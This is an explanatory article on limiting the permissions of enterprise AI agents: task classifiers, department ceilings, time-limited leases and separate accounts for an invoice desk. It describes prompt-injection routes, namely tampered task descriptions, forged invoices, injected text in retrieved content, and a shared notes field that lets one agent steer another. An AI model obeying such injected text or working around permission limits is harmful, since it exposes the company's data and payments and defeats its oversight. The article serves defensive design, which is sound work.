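- The classifier, a model trained to sort text, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A list of forbidden combinations removes one of two permissions that would be dangerous together. One rule takes web access away from an agent that can read an uploaded file, since the agent could send the file's contents to an outsider.

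The ceiling resembles a bot account's fixed role, which an administrator sets once for all tasks. The classifier partly replaces the bot's script. If C is the ceiling and T is the set of permissions the classifier predicts, the agent receives C ∩ T, minus any permissions the forbidden combinations remove. Unlike S, the bot's exact list of scripted actions, T is a prediction that may be wrong.

The system sets the agent's permissions before the agent starts work and without its input, so a misled agent cannot argue for more. The classifier, RoBERTa-large, is tiny by current standards, and Noyan trained it in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and in the main tests the system required at least 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest.

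### One task in an invented company

The tasks came from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, in which Noyan (2026) invented a software company with six departments and had a language model write 600 tasks that the company's employees might give an agent. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed. A human reviewer checked 60 tasks and, after a second look at the disagreements, found the label exactly right for 85% of them. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

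There are 15 permissions, such as reading the company database or sending email to outsiders. Four carry a risk weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1, so an agent with all of them has a total of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Suppose someone in the finance department asks an agent to compare an uploaded spreadsheet with figures in the database. The agent needs to read the database (weight 3) and the uploaded file (weight 1). The task uses 4 of the 31 points, so granting every permission would expose 27 points that the task doesn't need. The finance ceiling of 19 points removes 12 of those and leaves 15. A classifier that judged this task perfectly would remove the remaining 15.

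Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

### Removed exposure and refused work

| Checks in use | Average weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling alone | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier alone | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% |

These percentages make the system look better because they compare it with an agent that holds every permission in the company. A company that already gives its software fixed roles should use as its baseline the 22.35 points that remain with the ceiling in place. The classifier still removes 78% of those.

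Removed exposure can't be the only measure, because removing a permission the task needed raises the score just as removing a useless one does. A system that refused every permission would score 100%. In the table, adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the whole gain came from two tasks in which the ceiling had removed something the task required.

With the ceiling and classifier together, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The classifier alone caused 21 of these losses. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for letting the system block real work: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks really needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval around 23% runs from about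 16% to 32%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why the system missed the 10% limit.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six worked examples, wrongly withheld permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same setting. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing privileges between agents, includes a similar predictor that chose exactly the right privileges for about 91% of requests on average. The two results are hard to compare because the tasks differ, but even at 91%, about one request in 11 gets the wrong privileges.

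*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also recommends measuring wrongful refusals alongside prevented attacks. A refused task either fails or goes to a person who can grant more access. At a 23% refusal rate, about 46 of 200 varied tasks a day would fail or need a person's help. Those requests might get little scrutiny. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

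Forbidding certain combinations of permissions did not affect the score, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the restrictions reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes checking combinations while the agent works, and blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first. That would probably avoid most of the wrongful refusals, but the experiment did not test it.

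### A poisoned task description

The classifier does not check whether the task description has been tampered with. If an attacker can add "and email the results to our outside auditor", the classifier will probably grant the right to email outsiders. In the worst case, the agent receives every right in the department ceiling except the forbidden combinations. For the finance department this means all 19 points, because the invented company allows its finance staff both to read the database and to email outsiders. The agent is then about as exposed as one with an ordinary fixed role. None of Noyan's test tasks had been tampered with, so the experiment does not estimate how often such an attack would work.

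Whether a forger can influence the task description depends on how the agent receives its tasks. If a timer starts every run with the description "enter this week's invoices", a forged invoice reaches the agent but not the classifier. If the agent takes its tasks from incoming email, the email is the description, and anyone who can send email to that address can influence which permissions the agent gets.

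Noyan compared lists of permissions and did not run an agent. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, ran five small models on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. Text that the models retrieved during the tasks contained injected instructions. The test recorded the action each model chose next and submitted it under both broad permissions and permissions limited to the task. Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions under broad permissions, depending on the model, and in none under limited permissions.

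The zero result is less impressive than it looks because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions. Any working check would have stopped all such actions, and an attack that stayed within the task, such as entering the wrong amount for an invoice, would not have counted. A human also wrote the permissions for each task, which avoided the classifier's errors.

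The models' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. Each model got one more decision, and none of those decisions caused harm. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that blocked agents will look for another route, although a stronger model with more attempts might behave differently.

### Why the application's roles matter

Each of Noyan's 15 permissions corresponds to a separate credential or a limit that software can enforce, so a system can grant one and withhold another. A computer-use agent, however, signs in to the accounts payable system with one account and receives every permission in that account's role. If the vendor offers only one clerk role and it includes editing bank details, even a perfect classifier could only flag that permission as unnecessary, not remove it.

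Noyan encountered a milder form of this problem. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for about a third of the risk weight that the classifier wrongly granted. Noyan concludes that dividing permissions more finely would now help more than improving the classifier. A company that uses another company's accounting software may have to ask the vendor to divide the permissions.

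Even a narrow role permits a whole kind of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an ordinary permission can allow transfers but can't restrict them to sending $100 to Bob. Similarly, a role can let an agent enter invoices without limiting it to the amount printed on the PDF.

A company has more control over the desktop than over the application running on it. *TClone* (2026) uses recordings of people working in the same programs to limit which files and system resources an agent can reach, much as GSA based a bot's permissions on a video. The recordings are incomplete because agents also run scripts and other automation tools that people don't use directly. This method can keep an agent out of private folders and away from stored keys, but it can't stop the agent from clicking a button inside the accounts payable system.

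### Three accounts for the invoice desk

If the accounts payable system allows custom roles, the company can get much of the benefit of task scoping without a classifier. It creates three accounts and uses one per run:

| Account | Look up suppliers | Enter invoices | Edit bank details | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes | No | No | Answering a question about a supplier |
| Entry | Yes | Yes | No | The six o'clock invoice job |
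| Supplier change | Yes | No | Yes | One confirmed change of bank |

The invoice job uses the entry account. When an invoice shows an unfamiliar bank account number, the agent moves the file to a folder for a clerk. The clerk calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had, then fills in a short form with the supplier number and the new account number. The form starts a supplier-change run, which reads the form but never opens the invoice. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents establish that an action is authorised, also treats changes of payee as needing independent verification.

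Ordinary code chooses the account according to which job is starting, so the choice doesn't depend on a prediction that could be wrong or a description that a forger could manipulate. This suits an invoice desk because it has only a few kinds of job, whereas Noyan's classifier is meant for employees who might ask for almost anything.

At 200 invoices a day, an agent with the clerk role reads 200 documents from outsiders while able to edit bank details. With three accounts, it reads none of them while it can edit those details, and the supplier-change account is in use for perhaps one short run a day. The company could lose this protection by leaving the application signed in between runs, or by storing all three passwords where one agent can use them. In Copilot Studio, the safest setup would be a separate agent for each account.

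The extra accounts take work to maintain. Surapani and colleagues describe the upkeep of a software identity as running from creation and registration, through credential changes, to withdrawal. For an application account, that comes to at least five items: a defined role, a password in the vault, a named owner, a regular access review and closure when the job ends. Three accounts therefore need at least 15 items, and the company also has to write and maintain three rules that tie jobs to accounts, which brings the total to at least 18. The vendor may also charge for the extra users.

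The number of accounts matters because organisations neglect their upkeep. GSA did not complete the annual reviews for its 119 bots. If each bot had needed three accounts of its own, GSA would have had 357 to maintain.

Most of the protection comes from removing one right from the account that reads invoices. The reading account is worth having only if the company runs jobs that enter no data. The supplier-change account would be unnecessary if the clerk who phoned the supplier also typed in the new number, which would take a minute or two per change. The agent would then have one narrow account, and the company would again have five items to maintain.

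### Permissions on a short lease

Separate accounts work when the company knows at the start what a run will need. An agent investigating a software fault may discover only after reading the report that it needs to see the code. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier can't foresee this because it reads only the original request.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege for such cases. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved, called the envelope, but a ceiling forbids certain combinations. Each borrowed permission has a time limit and uses part of a budget that slowly refills. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

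The price per minute depends on which permissions the agent holds. In the researchers' example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. They multiply the total by 1.5 if the agent has one of the following and by 3 if it has two: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. The system refuses to grant the third. Repeated requests raise the price further.

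Suppose an agent that has seen untrusted text has to fix a fault in public code. The charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, and the charge for both reading and writing is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six at a slightly higher rate of 14. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. The agent sees these charges when it plans, so it can choose the option with the lower total.

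In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent try to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to 8 of the 30 private collections it asks for, and the ceiling stops it from publishing anything. Both examples come from a simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They show how the pricing works but are not evidence that a real agent would economise. Labels showing how powerful each tool is have only partly deterred agents from choosing the powerful ones.

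A lease does little to protect bank details, because an agent can change an account number in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend that permissions with irreversible effects either stay forbidden or require approval at each use. Many business applications also can't grant a permission for only a few minutes. The nearest equivalent at the invoice desk would be to keep the supplier-change account disabled and enable it only for a confirmed change.

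Their ceiling takes account of what the agent has already read, even after the permission to read it has expired, because the text may still influence the agent. The same rule would help in any office. An agent that has just read 200 invoices, for example, should start a new session, with only the clerk's form to read, before it uses the supplier-change account.

### Two narrow accounts that share a notes field

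Surapani and colleagues applied seven requirements for authorising agents to three typical set-ups, including Amazon's platform for building agents. They found that all three share a weakness, because the components pass along a credential but not the task it is meant for. The accounts payable system can check that the entry account may enter invoices, but not which invoice the agent was supposed to enter. Separate accounts help a little, since the account name at least indicates the kind of job.

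The review also explains why no single place is ideal for the check. Software close to the agent has information about the task, but the agent may bypass that software and reach the application another way. The application can enforce its decision but has little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places. They found no mechanism in any of their sources that limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted steps. For example, an agent allowed to look up a supplier's prices can repeat the lookup for every supplier and assemble a full price list.

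*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that companies have to limit how agents can affect one another as well as what each may do. Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others, or two agents whose permissions are dangerous only in combination.

Suppose the entry account can write in a supplier's notes field, and an agent using the supplier-change account reads that field. A forged invoice persuades the first agent to copy a sentence into the notes, and the second agent follows it. Parisel would measure the first agent's reach by adding the actions of every agent it can influence:

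- Entry agent: {look up supplier, enter invoice}
- Supplier-change agent: {look up supplier, edit bank details}
- Entry agent's effective reach: {look up supplier, enter invoice, edit bank details}

The last set matches the old clerk role, so the shared field has undone the separation of the accounts. Parisel treats this as a cautious estimate of what could happen, because a path between two agents doesn't prove that one can control the other. The theory is a method for reviewing a design, and no experiment has tested it.

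It could also overlook this case. Parisel counts a link between agents only if its score reaches a threshold that the company sets, and the score rises with the distance between the agents' resources in the company's structure. The worked example sets the threshold at about 0.219, to catch links between finance and engineering, but the highest-scoring pair of resources within finance reaches only about 0.055. A company worried about payment fraud would need a much lower threshold, because the people and software that could commit it together often work in the same department.

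At the invoice desk, the company can remove the link between the two agents. The supplier-change agent should read only the clerk's form, and the entry agent should not be able to write to that form or start a supplier-change run.
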